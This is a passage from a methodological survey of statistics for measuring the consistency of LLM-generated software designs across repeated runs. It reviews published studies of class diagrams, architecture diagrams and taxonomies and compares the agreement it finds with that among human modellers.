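Some measures compare whole outputs. They put equivalent outputs in the same group and calculate how evenly the runs are spread over the groups. If *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on are the groups' shares of the runs, the entropy is:

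*H* = −Σ *p*ᵢ log₂ *p*ᵢ

The entropy is 0 when all runs fall into one group and log₂ *R* when each of the *R* runs is in its own group. A1 and A3 are identical and the other three designs are all different, so the groups' shares are 0.4, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.2. The entropy is 1.92 bits, out of a possible 2.32 for five runs.

Entropy suits programs because a computer can group them by behaviour. *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* (2026) uses a simpler measure of the same kind. It had models translate requirements into logical formulas five times each, and it calculates the share of pairs of runs whose formulas are equivalent. For the library designs, this share is one in ten.

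Both calculations ignore how far apart the groups are. Model B's entropy is 1 bit, the highest possible for two runs, although B1 and B2 differ by only one class. Model A's is 0.92 bits, so A is slightly more consistent by entropy, but B is more consistent by Jaccard similarity. *Using Semantic Distance to Estimate Uncertainty in LLM-Based Code Generation* (2026) addresses this by adding a distance between groups of programs. The grouping can also be wrong. *Functional Entropy* (2026) uses an approximate judge of equivalence instead of running the programs, and acknowledges that the judge can put programs in the wrong group.

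A few runs will also miss some of the groups that a model can produce. The Good-Turing estimate, which *SENECA* (2026) describes, uses the share of outputs that are alone in their group as the probability that the next output will belong to a new group. For the library designs, this is three out of five, or 60%. *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) uses the same share to estimate the total number of groups as *kn* / (*n* − *f*₁), where *k* is the number of groups observed in *n* outputs and *f*₁ is the number of groups with a single output. The library designs fall into four groups, and the formula estimates a total of ten. The formula divides by zero if every output is unique, which will often happen with whole designs unless they are very small. The entropy is then log₂ *R*, which depends only on the number of runs, *R*.

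### Coefficient of variation of counts

The coefficient of variation is the standard deviation of a count divided by its mean:

CV = *s* / *x̄*

The library designs have 4, 4, 4, 4 and 5 classes, so the mean is 4.2, the standard deviation is 0.45 and the coefficient of variation is 11%. The coefficient requires no matching, and it can be used to compare the variation in counts of different sizes, such as 12 classes and 60 methods. It is a quick way to check whether some runs produce much larger designs than others.

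The coefficient of variation doesn't measure whether the designs contain the same elements. Model A's three designs all have four classes, so its coefficient is 0%, even though A2 has `Reservation` where the others have `Fine`. The coefficient also becomes very large when the mean is small. If five of ten runs have one inheritance relationship and the other five have none, it is 105%.

### Correcting for chance

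Some agreement would occur even if each run picked its elements at random. Fleiss's kappa, a statistic for measuring agreement among several raters, subtracts an estimate of it. Each run becomes a rater that marks every element on a list as present or absent. *Towards Consistent Detection of Cognitive Distortions* (2025) uses kappa in this way for labels that LLMs gave to texts in repeated runs. The library calculation has four steps:

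1. For each class, find the share of pairs of runs that agree, either by both including it or by both omitting it. If *n* of *R* runs include it, the share is [*n*(*n* − 1) + (*R* − *n*)(*R* − *n* − 1)] / [*R*(*R* − 1)]. This gives 1 for `Member`, `Book` and `Loan`, 0.4 for `Fine` and `Copy`, and 0.6 for `Reservation`.
2. Average these shares. The observed agreement is 4.4 / 6, or 0.733.
3. Find the agreement expected by chance. The table has 21 ones in 30 cells, so a random cell is a one with probability 0.7. Two random cells match with probability 0.7² + 0.3², or 0.58.
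4. Calculate κ = (observed − expected) / (1 − expected). This is (0.733 − 0.58) / 0.42, or 0.37.

The mean Jaccard similarity of 0.69 and the kappa of 0.37 describe the same designs. They differ mostly because kappa subtracts the agreement expected by chance. Before that subtraction, the observed agreement is 0.733, which is close to the mean Jaccard similarity. If designs of the same sizes drew their classes at random from these six, their mean Jaccard similarity would be 0.55. The actual mean is 31% of the way from 0.55 to 1, which is close to kappa.

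The chance level can be far lower when there are more elements to choose from. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026), ten models each made 30 selections from a list of 200 constraints. Random selection would have produced a mean Jaccard similarity of 0.054. Mistral Large 3 reached 0.072, and GPT-5.5 reached 0.405, which is far above chance here but would be below chance for the library.

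Krippendorff's alpha is a close relative of kappa that starts from disagreement. Krippendorff (2011), in *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability*, defines it as:

α = 1 − *D*ₒ / *D*ₑ

Here *D*ₒ is the observed disagreement and *D*ₑ is the disagreement expected by chance. For the library designs, *D*ₒ is 0.267. *D*ₑ is the probability that two different cells of the table, drawn at random, do not match. This is 2 × 21 × 9 / (30 × 29), or 0.434, so alpha is 0.39. Alpha is slightly higher than kappa because kappa assumes an infinite sample when estimating chance agreement.

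The difference disappears with larger samples. In *Measuring inter-rater reliability for nominal data*, Zapf, Castell and colleagues (2016) simulated 81 scenarios with complete data and found no considerable difference between alpha and Fleiss's kappa. Alpha was much better when values were missing. After the researchers deleted half of the ratings at random, alpha's estimates barely changed, while those of Fleiss's kappa were off by more than 20%. Missing values are common when comparing a detail of a design. For example, only runs that connect `Customer` and `Account` can choose between aggregation and composition for that relationship. Those runs may also differ from the others in other ways, so the values may not be missing at random, and the simulation does not cover that case.

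Both statistics can be low even when raters nearly always agree. *Measuring the State of Open Science in Transportation Using Large Language Models* (2026) reports 69% agreement and a kappa of 0.49 on whether research papers cited their data, but 92% agreement and a kappa of only 0.36 on whether a data repository was available. When nearly all the answers are the same, chance alone would produce high agreement, so a few disagreements lower kappa sharply.

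*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) ran into the same difficulty in its nuclear proliferation scenarios, where models almost always chose the same option, and treats alpha there as unstable. For its escalation scenarios, it also reports the share of prompts on which all five runs gave the same answer, which was 43% across all models. *Semiotic Relations and Proof Methods* (2026), which used LLMs to label arguments, warns that alpha alone would make some kinds of text look less reliably labelled even though their raw agreement was the highest. It is therefore best to report both the raw and the corrected figures.

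### Which absent elements to count

In step 1, two runs that both omit a class count as agreeing about it, so kappa depends on which absent classes are on the list. None of the five designs has an `Author`, `Publisher`, `Branch` or `Librarian` class, but adding these four to the list raises kappa from 0.37 to 0.67.

| Classes on the list | Observed agreement | Expected agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
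| The 6 that appear | 0.73 | 0.58 | 0.37 |
| 10 | 0.84 | 0.51 | 0.67 |
| 20 | 0.92 | 0.67 | 0.76 |
| No limit | approaches 1 | approaches 1 | approaches 0.81 |

Nogueira and colleagues rate values below 0.40 as poor and values above 0.75 as excellent. On this scale, including 14 classes that no run proposed can raise agreement from poor to excellent, while mean Jaccard similarity stays at 0.69.

The limit of 0.81 is the average number of classes that two designs share, 3.4, divided by the average number in a design, 4.2. For two raters, this is the F-measure, or F1 score. Evans (2025), in *F-measure*, shows this effect with an example in which two raters both answer yes on 227 items and disagree on 81. Kappa is 0.675 with 192 joint absences, and it rises towards the F-measure of 0.849 as Evans adds more.

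Short lists make the problem worse. If each model's list contains only the classes from its own runs, kappa is 0.17 for A and −0.11 for B. If both lists contain all six classes, kappa is 0.50 for A and 0.56 for B. Adding `Reservation`, a class that only A produced, raises B's kappa by 0.67.

| Measure | Model A | Model B | More consistent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean Jaccard similarity | 0.73 | 0.80 | B |
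| Entropy | 0.92 bits | 1.00 bit | A |
| Coefficient of variation | 0% | 16% | A |
| Kappa, own classes only | 0.17 | −0.11 | A |
| Kappa, all six classes | 0.50 | 0.56 | B |

The difference between three runs and two is too small to support any of these rankings, but the table shows how much a researcher's choice of measure can affect them. The safest practice is to choose the measure and the list before generating any designs. The list might come from the nouns in the requirements or from an earlier set of runs. If it must come from the designs under study, every model needs the same list, and adding another model means recalculating all the scores.

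General thresholds don't solve this problem. *Can Large Language Models Reliably Code Qualitative Humanitarian Data?* (2026) follows Krippendorff's usual criteria, under which an alpha of at least 0.80 is reliable and 0.67 to 0.79 is tentative. Zapf and colleagues advise caution with any such cutoff because agreement coefficients depend strongly on how common each category is.

### Pass^k, which needs an oracle

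The measures so far compare outputs with one another. Pass^k (read "pass hat k") is the probability that *k* independent attempts at a task all succeed, so someone or something has to judge each attempt. *τ-bench* (2024) introduced it for customer-service agents, for which one success in several attempts is not enough. If *c* of *n* attempts at a task succeed, the estimate for that task is:

pass^k = C(*c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

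C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* attempts from *n*. The benchmark score is the average over tasks. The better-known pass@k is the probability that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds.

A model may solve many tasks at least once but few of them every time. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) gave models 20 attempts at each of 507 business tasks. Kimi-K3 succeeded at least once on 93.9% of the tasks, but it succeeded on all 20 attempts (pass^20) for only 17.6%. Claude Opus 5 had the highest pass^20, at 47.5%. GPT-6 Astra ranked fifth by average success and second by pass^20.

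A model can be highly consistent and still have a low pass^k. Zhou, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Accuracy, Stability, and Repeated-Run Reliability of Large Language Models*, ran 16 models five times on each of 100 programming problems. With the more detailed of two prompts, Qwen-Turbo passed in 34% of its runs, and all five runs passed on 32% of the problems. Its average variance per problem, the lowest in the study, implies that two of its runs on the same problem would both pass or both fail about 98% of the time. Most of this agreement came from repeated failures. Pass^k can also be high when textual agreement is low, because two successful programs can be completely different.

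The estimate for a single task is unstable when *k* is close to *n*. *AgentWorld* (2026) gives the example of an agent that succeeds in 8 of 10 trials, for a pass^8 of 1/45, or 2.2%, and describes this as the chance that eight users in a row would have a good experience. If the agent's true success rate is 80%, however, that chance is 0.8⁸, or 17%. One more success would have raised the estimate to 20%, and two more would have raised it to 100%. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (Milletarì and Kundu, 2026) explains that the formula is right on average, while putting the observed rate into *p*ᵏ gives an overestimate on average. The formula works best when its results are averaged over many tasks.

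Developers can use pass^k for the parts of a design they can test. For the bank, it could measure how often *k* designs in a row allow joint accounts. They cannot calculate it for a choice with no agreed right answer, such as where to put the interest calculation.

### How pooling distorts scores

Combining each model's runs into one list before comparing models can hide much of their disagreement, because the combined list contains more elements than any single run. Suppose two models each have 20 optional classes to choose from, and each run has a 30% chance of including each class. The mean Jaccard similarity between one run from each model would be 0.18. After ten runs, each model's combined list would contain about 19 of the 20 classes, and the similarity of the two lists would be about 0.95. *Challenges of Auditing* avoids this problem by comparing individual runs and averaging afterwards.

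Reducing each model's runs to their most common answer also removes the variation between runs. *Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations* (2026) had models answer survey questions on behalf of 340 respondents, ten times each, and calculated alpha from the individual runs. On one question about vaccine safety, alpha was 0.60 for GPT-5.4-mini and 0.97 for both Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash, a difference that would have been hidden if only the most common answer for each respondent had been kept.

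Output length also affects agreement scores. A design with 20 classes will usually cover more of a combined list than a design with ten, whether or not the extra classes are sensible. Jaccard similarity penalises the difference in length, so these two designs cannot score above 0.5 even if the longer one contains every class in the shorter one. Chance agreement rises when all the designs are long. Two random selections of two elements from ten have an expected similarity of 0.14, compared with 0.67 for two random selections of eight. Nogueira and colleagues found the same bias towards larger sets in several measures that do not correct for chance.

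A model with more runs than the others can dominate the pooled frequencies. `Copy` appears in both of B's library designs and none of A's three, so its pooled frequency is 40%, whereas giving the two models equal weight would make it 50%. If A had produced ten designs, all without `Copy`, the pooled frequency would fall to 17%, although neither model had changed. Averaging within each model first, and then across models, prevents this. A model that produces long designs can also dominate, because it adds elements to the shared list and the other models' shared omission of them counts as agreement.

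The mean over all ten library pairs, 0.69, has a similar defect. It combines three pairs from A, one from B and six across the models, and these proportions depend only on how many times each model was run. The three separate means are more informative.

### Uncertainty

Ten runs produce 45 pairs, but the pairs are not independent, because each run belongs to nine of them. Suppose nine designs are identical and the tenth has nothing in common with them. The mean Jaccard similarity is 0.80, and treating the pairs as independent gives a standard error of 0.06. The jackknife gives a better estimate by leaving out one run at a time and recalculating the mean. The mean is 1.00 without the tenth design and 0.78 without any one of the others. The resulting standard error is 0.20, more than three times as large.

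A *bootstrap* can produce a confidence interval. The program draws ten runs at random from the original ten, with replacement, so that some runs appear more than once and others not at all. It calculates the score for the new set, repeats this a few thousand times, and takes the middle 95% of the scores as the interval. The program should draw runs rather than pairs, and it should skip any pair made of two copies of the same run, since these would always agree perfectly.

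Zapf and colleagues recommend bootstrap confidence intervals for kappa and alpha because the standard formula for kappa usually gave intervals that were too narrow in their simulations. They resample the objects that the raters judged. This makes sense for biopsies drawn from a larger population of patients, but a design's classes are not a random sample, and the usual question is what another run would produce. Nogueira and colleagues treat the runs as the sample and the list of elements as fixed when they calculate an interval for their own measure, which equals Fleiss's kappa for ones and zeros. For the library designs, this interval is about 0.15 to 0.58. It is only a rough guide because the formula assumes many runs from a single source, and these are five runs from two models.

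When all runs agree, resampling gives an interval of zero width, because every resampled set is also unanimous. Milletarì and Kundu note that a perfect success record likewise gives an estimated standard error of zero without proving that success is certain. A direct calculation is more useful. If a model omits `Member` with probability *d*, ten runs all include it with probability (1 − *d*)¹⁰. This falls to 5% when *d* is 26%, so ten unanimous runs are compatible with an omission rate of up to 26%, at one-sided 95% confidence.

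| Unanimous runs | Highest compatible dissent rate |
|---|---|
| 3 | 63% |
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 30 | 10% |
| 59 | 5% |

These bounds apply to an element chosen in advance. Picking out the unanimous elements afterwards is riskier because some may be unanimous by chance. If a model has 50 optional elements and includes each one 75% of the time, about three of them will appear in all ten runs.

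### How many runs, tasks and models

More runs of one task give a more precise score for that task, but they reveal little about other tasks. Milletarì and Kundu express this for success rates. With *M* tasks and *N* runs of each, the variance of the average is:

Var = (*τ*² + *w* / *N*) / *M*

Here *τ*² is the variance between tasks and *w* is the average variance between runs of the same task. Increasing *N* reduces only the second term. In a simulation with 20 tasks and 20 runs of each, the standard error was 0.073, whereas treating the 400 results as independent would have given 0.025.

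For a fixed number of runs, the same statistical model gives a smaller standard error when the runs are divided among more tasks. In their simulation, success rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so *τ*² is 1/12 and *w* is 1/6. With 400 runs, the expected standard error is 0.068 for 20 tasks with 20 runs each, 0.038 for 80 tasks with five runs each, and 0.029 for 200 tasks with two runs each. Agreement scores may not follow this formula exactly, because they compare pairs of runs, but variation between tasks limits their precision in the same way.

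*Large Language Models as Supervised Extraction Assistants* (2026) provides some evidence that agreement depends more on the task than on the run. DeepSeek answered the same 44 questions about one research paper eight times, and the similarity of its answers was measured. Mean similarity for each pair of runs stayed between 0.63 and 0.70, but similarity varied much more between questions. Questions that asked for descriptions averaged 0.75, and a need for justification lowered the score by about 0.20. Design requests often require justification, so a consistency score from simple factual questions may overestimate the consistency of generated designs.

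Five runs on each of several dozen tasks is a reasonable plan for estimating average agreement across many kinds of system. Claims about individual elements of one design need more runs, perhaps 20 to 30, because ten leave the rate of disagreement too uncertain. Studies with many tasks can estimate uncertainty by resampling the tasks and keeping each task's runs together, as *One Success Isn't Reliability* does with its 507 tasks.

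Cross-model comparisons need the same number of runs from each model, and at least two so that run-to-run agreement can be calculated for comparison. Five models make ten pairs, but these pairs aren't independent because each model belongs to four of them. Models from the same developer may also resemble one another. A study of three or four models can therefore describe those models, but it can't support an interval estimate for LLMs in general.

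Published evaluations often leave out basic information. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) argues that success rates too often come from a single run and that papers too rarely state how many runs they used. To interpret agreement between designs, readers need the numbers of runs, tasks and models, the exact model versions and settings, the failure rate, and the matching rule. They also need separate scores within and across models, the list of elements behind any kappa or alpha, and an interval with a note on whether the researchers resampled runs or tasks. Publishing the table of ones and zeros for each task takes little space and lets other people calculate other measures.

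## Agreement found in studies of generated designs

Storck and colleagues note that earlier studies of generated architecture diagrams did not systematically report how stable the diagrams were across repeated runs. One obstacle to repeating runs is cost. In *How Well Do LLMs Generate Taxonomies in the SE Domain?*, Nakashima, Ishimoto and colleagues (2026) had LLMs build taxonomies of software problems from bug reports, code and similar material. They estimated that five repetitions of the full experiment would cost about $2,307, so they repeated it on only the cheapest of the eight datasets.

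Four studies with repeated runs provide most of the available figures:

| Study | Output | Models | Runs | Outputs in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rouabhia and Hadjadj | Methods for one class diagram | 9 | 10 per model | 90 |
| Iftikhar and Rausch | Class diagrams for two systems | 3 | 10 per model and prompt | 540 |
| Storck and colleagues | Two architecture diagrams for each of two projects | 1 | 10 per project | 40 |
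| Nakashima and colleagues | One taxonomy | 5 | 5 per model and method | 50 |

The scores from these four studies cannot be ranked together because the studies measure different things. One measures shared names, another the variance of a quality score, and another the number of boxes and arrows. These measures differ more than the five similarity metrics that Seibert compared, and even those had to be converted to a common scale first. Seibert warns that the conversion may have treated some of them unfairly. A new score is comparable with a published one only if both measure the same thing in the same way.

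### Method names from nine models

Rouabhia and Hadjadj gave each model a diagram with 21 classes and 17 relationships but no methods. They also supplied 21 use cases, which describe step by step how people use the system. They asked for one method per business action, named with a verb from the domain and placed in the class responsible for that action. The models could not add classes. The 90 resulting diagrams contain 3,373 methods, about 37 each.

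The study measures consensus in three ways. For *Top-Method Consensus*, the researchers normalised capitals and punctuation in the method names from all 90 diagrams, took the 37 most common names, and calculated the share of them that each model produced. *Core-Method Consensus* uses a similar list without the normalisation. It includes the average share of the list that a model covers in a run and the share of models that produce each name.

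*Structural Placement Consistency* measures whether the models put these methods in the same classes. A method's dominant class is the one that contains it most often across all the diagrams. The score for a method *m* is:

SPC(*m*) = (models that put *m* in its dominant class) / (models that produce *m*)

| Result | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the 37 names in a model's ten runs combined | 43.2% (Mistral) | 86.5% (Qwen 3) |
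| Share of the 37 names in a model's average run | 25.9% (Grok 3) | 45.1% (Claude 3.7) |
| Share of models that use a method's dominant class | 50% (`acceptRequest`) | 100% (about two-thirds of the methods) |

The placement score averages 92.7% over the 37 methods.

The first two rows differ mostly because combining runs inflates coverage. Qwen 3 covers 86.5% of the list in ten combined runs but only 42.7% in an average run, so a developer who runs it once can expect fewer than half of the common names. Only the per-run figure is comparable with a score from single designs.

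A model with low combined coverage can still be consistent from run to run. Mistral had the lowest combined coverage, at 43.2%, or 16 of the 37 names. The lowest average coverage per run in the study was 25.9%, or between nine and ten names, so Mistral's average run covered at least that much. If the two lists are nearly the same, Mistral's 16 names therefore appeared, on average, in at least 60% of its runs. The equivalent figure for Qwen 3, which had the highest combined coverage, is 49%, so Mistral repeated its own common names more reliably.

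An appendix to the paper gives a second, much stricter definition of Top-Method Consensus, which is the number of top names that all the models share divided by the number that at least one model has. Only a handful of the 37 names came from all nine models, so this definition would give the list a score of around 15%. A new score is comparable with the published 43.2% to 86.5% only if it uses the coverage definition.

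### Consensus as a proxy for correctness

Rouabhia and Hadjadj argue that this convergence is a reason to trust the elements the models agree on. The nine models they tested come from eight companies and differ in design, yet all nine produced the methods `assignRole`, `verifyEmail`, `updatePassword` and `cancelRequest`. These methods correspond to basic actions in the use cases, and the models mostly put them in the same classes. They conclude that LLMs have learned the domain's essential meaning, and suggest that developers prioritize methods and placements on which several models agree, both for automation and for expert review.

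The way the list was built weakens this argument. Its 37 names come from the same outputs that are scored against it, so every model helped determine the list used to score it. Claude 3.7 had the most influence because it averaged 73 methods per run and supplied 22% of the pool, while Mistral averaged 20 and supplied 6%. Length also limits the score directly, since an average Mistral run would cover only 55% of the list even if all its methods were on it. It would be fairer to build the list from eight models, weighted equally, and score the ninth against it.

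The dominant classes have the same problem. A class is dominant because it is the most popular choice, so even random placement would score well. If three models each produced one diagram and chose at random between two classes, the expected score would be 75%. The score also leaves out models that never produced the method. `sendPasswordResetConfirmation` scores 100%, but only three of the nine models produced it. Eight models produced `acceptRequest`, and only four of them used its dominant class, `CollectionRequest`.

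Much of the remaining agreement could be explained by shared inputs, since all the models received the same classes, use cases and naming rules. If a use case describes a user updating a password, the rule about domain verbs leads almost directly to `updatePassword`, and a class called `UserCredentials` is an obvious place for it. Models could agree by following the wording closely, even without any wider understanding of waste recycling.

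Rouabhia and Hadjadj write that the convergence arose "without explicit shared prompts or references". But they describe a standardised prompt in their method section and print its instructions in an appendix, where they state that every model and run received them. They may mean only that the models never saw one another's answers or a list of expected names. That would be correct, but the nine sets of answers would still depend on the common input.

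The most important gap is that nobody checked whether the methods were right, so the study cannot show how often an agreed method was necessary or how often all the models missed a necessary one. The study also did not test its suggestion that differences in placement probably reflect valid alternatives rather than errors. To support using consensus as a proxy for correctness, experts would need to judge both common and rare methods without knowing how many models had produced each.

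The results do show, more narrowly, that given detailed use cases and a fixed set of classes, models from different companies often choose identical names, which makes their outputs easier to match. The figures can't be assumed to hold when models have to invent the classes themselves. The paper variously calls the last-placed model Mixtral 8×22B, Mistral 8×7B and Mistral Medium 3, so its identity is uncertain.

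### A stability index that stays high

Iftikhar and Rausch left more design choices open. They asked ChatGPT 4o-mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash to design a hospital billing system and a network of weather sensors from descriptions that named no design principles or patterns. They used three wordings of each description, combined each wording with three prompting methods, and ran every combination ten times per model at a temperature of 0.5.

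Standard prompting supplied only the task. The second method added a role for the model, a set of design rules and a self-check. The third also added five worked examples, each with a weaker design by an LLM and a preferred design by human experts. The researchers scored the diagrams against one reference design per system, and then summarised the variation in a Stability Index:

SI = 1 / (1 + *σ*²ₚᵣₒₘₚₜ + *σ*²ᵣᵤₙ)

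The two variances measure how much scores differ between wordings and between repeated runs. The index is 1 when both are zero. The paper does not state which score the variances are calculated from, although all its quality scores lie between 0 and 1.

That range prevents the index from falling very low. If *x* lies between 0 and 1, *x*² is never larger than *x*, so the variance of values with mean *μ* is at most *μ* − *μ*², which peaks at 0.25 when *μ* is 0.5. The two variances therefore add up to at most 0.5, and the index cannot fall below 1/1.5, or 2/3. With the sample formula for variance, which divides by one less than the number of values, the lower limit for three wordings and ten runs is slightly smaller, at about 0.62.

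| Standard deviation from each source | Stability Index |
|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.995 |
| 0.10 | 0.98 |
| 0.20 | 0.93 |
| 0.30 | 0.85 |
| 0.50 | 0.67 |

An index of 0.93 looks excellent, but it allows a standard deviation of 0.20 between wordings and another 0.20 between runs. With the floor in mind, the published values look different:

| Model | Standard prompt | Design rules | Rules and examples |
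|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT 4o-mini | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.77 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.905 | 0.905 | 0.907 |

Claude's 0.77 is less than a third of the way from the floor to 1. Its scores under the standard prompt varied widely. For ordinary classes in the sensor network, the F1 score against the reference was 0.63 with one wording and about 0.10 with each of the other two.

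An index of 1.00 does not require identical results. With rules and examples, Claude's F1 scores for relationships in the hospital system were 0.47, 0.33 and 0.44 for the three wordings. Their variance is only 0.0035. If this were the only variation, the index would be 0.996, which rounds to 1.00.

Adding the variances also hides where the instability comes from. Iftikhar and Rausch describe Claude as highly consistent when they repeated the same prompt, and Gemini as variable across both runs and wordings. Yet the standard-prompt index puts Claude below Gemini. A developer who will use one fixed prompt needs the run variance on its own.

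ChatGPT 4o-mini has the best possible index in all three columns. Under the standard prompt, it matched none of the abstract classes in either reference. An abstract class holds what several other classes have in common, as `Sensor` does for different kinds of sensor. In the hospital system, the model's F1 score for ordinary classes was 0.40 whatever the prompt's wording, and its score for relationships was zero. The model was stable because its designs consistently matched the reference poorly.

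The index also does not reflect declines in quality. When the researchers added design rules and examples, ChatGPT's F1 score for ordinary classes in the sensor network fell from 0.29 to 0.17 and its F1 score for relationships fell from 0.12 to zero, but its index remained at 1.00.

None of the 270 diagrams of the sensor network contained the Observer pattern, in which an object notifies others when its state changes. The reference used this pattern to connect a weather station to the systems that need its readings. The researchers interpret its absence as a failure to infer behaviour that the description only implied. The models agreed perfectly in leaving it out, but Observer may not be the only good solution, since a message broker could also pass on the readings. Deciding whether the omission was a failure would require checking whether the generated designs could deliver the readings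 another way.

The index is also limited because it compares only the designs' scores. For example, one hospital diagram might include `InsuranceBilling` but omit `SelfPayBilling`, while another does the reverse. The two can have the same F1 score, and therefore no variance, even though their content differs. A pairwise measure such as Jaccard similarity would detect this difference.

### Entities vary less than relationships

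Storck and colleagues measured variation between runs without a reference. Their pipeline used GPT-5.1 to recover architecture diagrams from the work items of two projects, which had 89 and 193 items. The first prompt produced a system context diagram, and the second used that diagram to divide the system into containers. Across ten runs, the number of edges varied much more than the number of nodes. The table gives the coefficient of variation for each count.

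| Diagram and element | Project A (89 items) | Project B (193 items) |
|---|---|---|
| System context, nodes | 6.6% | 15.2% |
| System context, edges | 16.8% | 33.0% |
| Containers, nodes | 9.6% | 15.5% |
| Containers, edges | 26.4% | 38.3% |

In every case, the relative variation for edges was two to three times that for nodes. Seven nodes appeared in 70% of project A's context diagrams and 60% of project B's. Project B's context diagrams had 7 to 18 edges.

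Several causes probably contribute. Seven nodes form 21 pairs, so a diagram has more possible edges than nodes. Adding a node also usually adds at least one edge. Some of the variation came from drawing conventions, such as whether a request and its response share an arrow. A clearer rule could remove that variation without improving the model's ability to infer how the system operates.

The edge counts suggest that runs share a stable core of connections and differ mainly in what they add to it. In both projects, the most common number of edges in the container diagrams was also the smallest. For project B, this number was 4, but the mean was 5.4 because some runs had many more. The counts cannot confirm this interpretation, because diagrams with equal counts can contain different elements.

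Storck and colleagues inspected the diagrams and found that their content overlapped strongly, but did not measure the overlap. The percentages they report describe variation in counts, so they are best compared with other figures of that kind, not with Jaccard scores.

They also report that variation grew along the chain of prompts, which they attribute to small differences in the first diagram affecting the second. All four relative figures rose, although the figure for project B's nodes rose only from 15.2% to 15.5%. Part of the increase comes from dividing by a smaller mean. The published figures imply that project B's mean node count fell from about 6.8 in the context diagrams to 5.5 in the container diagrams, while the standard deviation fell from 1.03 to 0.85, so the node count varied less in absolute terms in the second step. Repeating that step with one fixed context diagram would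 separate the variation it adds from the variation carried over from the first step.

Other studies are consistent with the gap between entities and relationships, although they measure accuracy rather than agreement between runs. In *From Textual Requirements to Microservice Architectures*, Albuquerque, Renan and colleagues (2026) asked OpenAI's o3 to divide two small systems into microservices and compared the results with existing implementations.

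| Prompt | F1 for services | F1 for communication links |
|---|---|---|
| No example | 0.79 | 0.61 |
| With an example | 0.97 | 0.82 |

Without an example, the model added three services and 34 links that were not in the implementations. Albuquerque and colleagues ran each condition only once per system and warn that the figures are not estimates of run-to-run stability.

Rouabhia and Hadjadj told the models to preserve the classes and relationships in the original diagram. GPT-4o preserved an average of 71% of the classes but only 40% of the relationships, while Llama 4 preserved 99% and 84%. Five of the nine models preserved relationships less well than classes, even though they only had to copy both. Two models preserved everything, and Claude 3.7 and Qwen 3 did very slightly better on relationships.

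A new score of 90% for classes is no reason to expect a higher score for relationships. In a system with several services, the relationships may matter more to the developer than the classes, because they determine which parts depend on one another and which will fail together.

### Taxonomies, services and complete programs

A taxonomy is simpler than an architecture, but a model still has to decide what its elements are. Nakashima and colleagues tested two methods for generating taxonomies. TnT-LLM uses repeated LLM calls to propose and revise categories, while CLIMB groups similar items by their embeddings and then has an LLM name the groups. For the repeated runs, five models used each method five times on 81 issues about inconsistent results from program-analysis tools.

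The researchers compared each result with a human taxonomy and reported the range, meaning the highest score minus the lowest. Depending on the model, the share of human categories approximately recovered had a range of 0.03 to 0.16 for TnT-LLM and 0.03 to 0.11 for CLIMB. The ranges were larger for a similarity score that also accounts for structure, at 5 to 22 points for TnT-LLM and 2 to 10 for CLIMB. On that score, TnT-LLM averaged 52 points and CLIMB averaged 59 for this dataset.

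These ranges don't directly measure agreement between runs, because two taxonomies can recover the same share of the human categories but miss different ones. A range also tends to grow with the number of runs, since another run can widen it but never narrow it, so a range from ten runs would not be comparable with these ranges from five.

Agreement on the size of a design is not informative if the prompt or the algorithm has already fixed that size. With CLIMB, four of the five models produced taxonomies with the same number of nodes in every run, but the researchers had specified the number of categories, and CLIMB creates exactly that many groups. TnT-LLM received the same target but still varied by one or two nodes. *MicroAgent* (2026), which divides existing applications into microservices, also supplies the number of services in advance and sets the temperature to zero to limit variation.

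Programs that score the same on tests of behaviour can still give developers different structures to maintain. *Reasoning effort, not tool access, buys first-try reliability in agentic code generation* (2026) describes seven attempts by Claude Opus 4.6 to build the same software with the same settings. Two of them scored 41 out of 42 for functionality, but one had 890 lines in 17 source files and the other had 823 lines in 10, so they differed mainly in how the model divided the code.

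Evidence on algorithms suggests that several models produce more variety than one. *DivAlgo* (2026) measures this with the Vendi score, which can be read as an effective number of distinct solutions. The best single-model approach, with prompts designed to produce varied answers, scored 8.83. Combining such answers from several models raised the score by only 8%, to 9.53, at three times the generation cost. Most of the variety was therefore already available from one model. The result might differ for designs, because a class diagram involves choices about names and boundaries that an algorithm does not.

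The figures in all these studies also may not apply to newer models, which may be more or less consistent. Rouabhia and Hadjadj used models from May 2024 to May 2025, and Storck and colleagues used a version of GPT-5.1 from November 2025. Newer models need fresh measurements of their absolute scores, but the problems with circular lists, compressed indices and element counts will remain.

### How far human designers agree

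Whether 70% agreement between runs is low depends partly on how much competent designers agree when given the same requirements. If they all produced the same design, variation between runs would be a sign of error, but if they regularly differ, some variation is to be expected.

Practitioners of data modelling, the design of the structures in which a system stores information, have long disagreed about whether competent modellers would produce different models from the same requirements. Simsion, Shanks and Milton (2012), in *Data modeling*, explain that people have generally regarded data modelling as description, in which the modeller observes the world and represents it. On that view, two good modellers should reach similar results. When an interviewer put the question to leading practitioners, their answers conflicted sharply, according to *Thought Leaders on Data Modeling, Part 2*.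 Several believed that there should be one right model, with differences only in notation and perhaps in names.

Hadar and Soffer (2006), in *Variations in Conceptual Modeling*, start from the observation that different people commonly build different models of the same domain, all of which may be similarly adequate. They collected models from people, sorted the differences into types, and attributed them to vague criteria for deciding how to represent reality. For example, nothing about a library determines whether a fine should be a class or an attribute of a loan.

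Hadar and Soffer also examined two formal frameworks that give modellers firmer rules. Both might reduce variation, but they are not fully consistent with each other, so Hadar and Soffer recommend applying only one. People who followed the same framework could then agree more closely without producing better designs than people who followed the other. A shared prompt with detailed rules can raise agreement between LLMs in the same way.

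Experience does not seem to change which parts of a problem analysts notice. *Visibility of Domain Elements in the Elicitation Process* (2024) compared 33 novice analysts with 23 who had two to four years of experience and 17 who had at least five. The analysts had to identify the activities and concepts in a problem domain, a step that comes before design. The three groups tended to identify similar elements.

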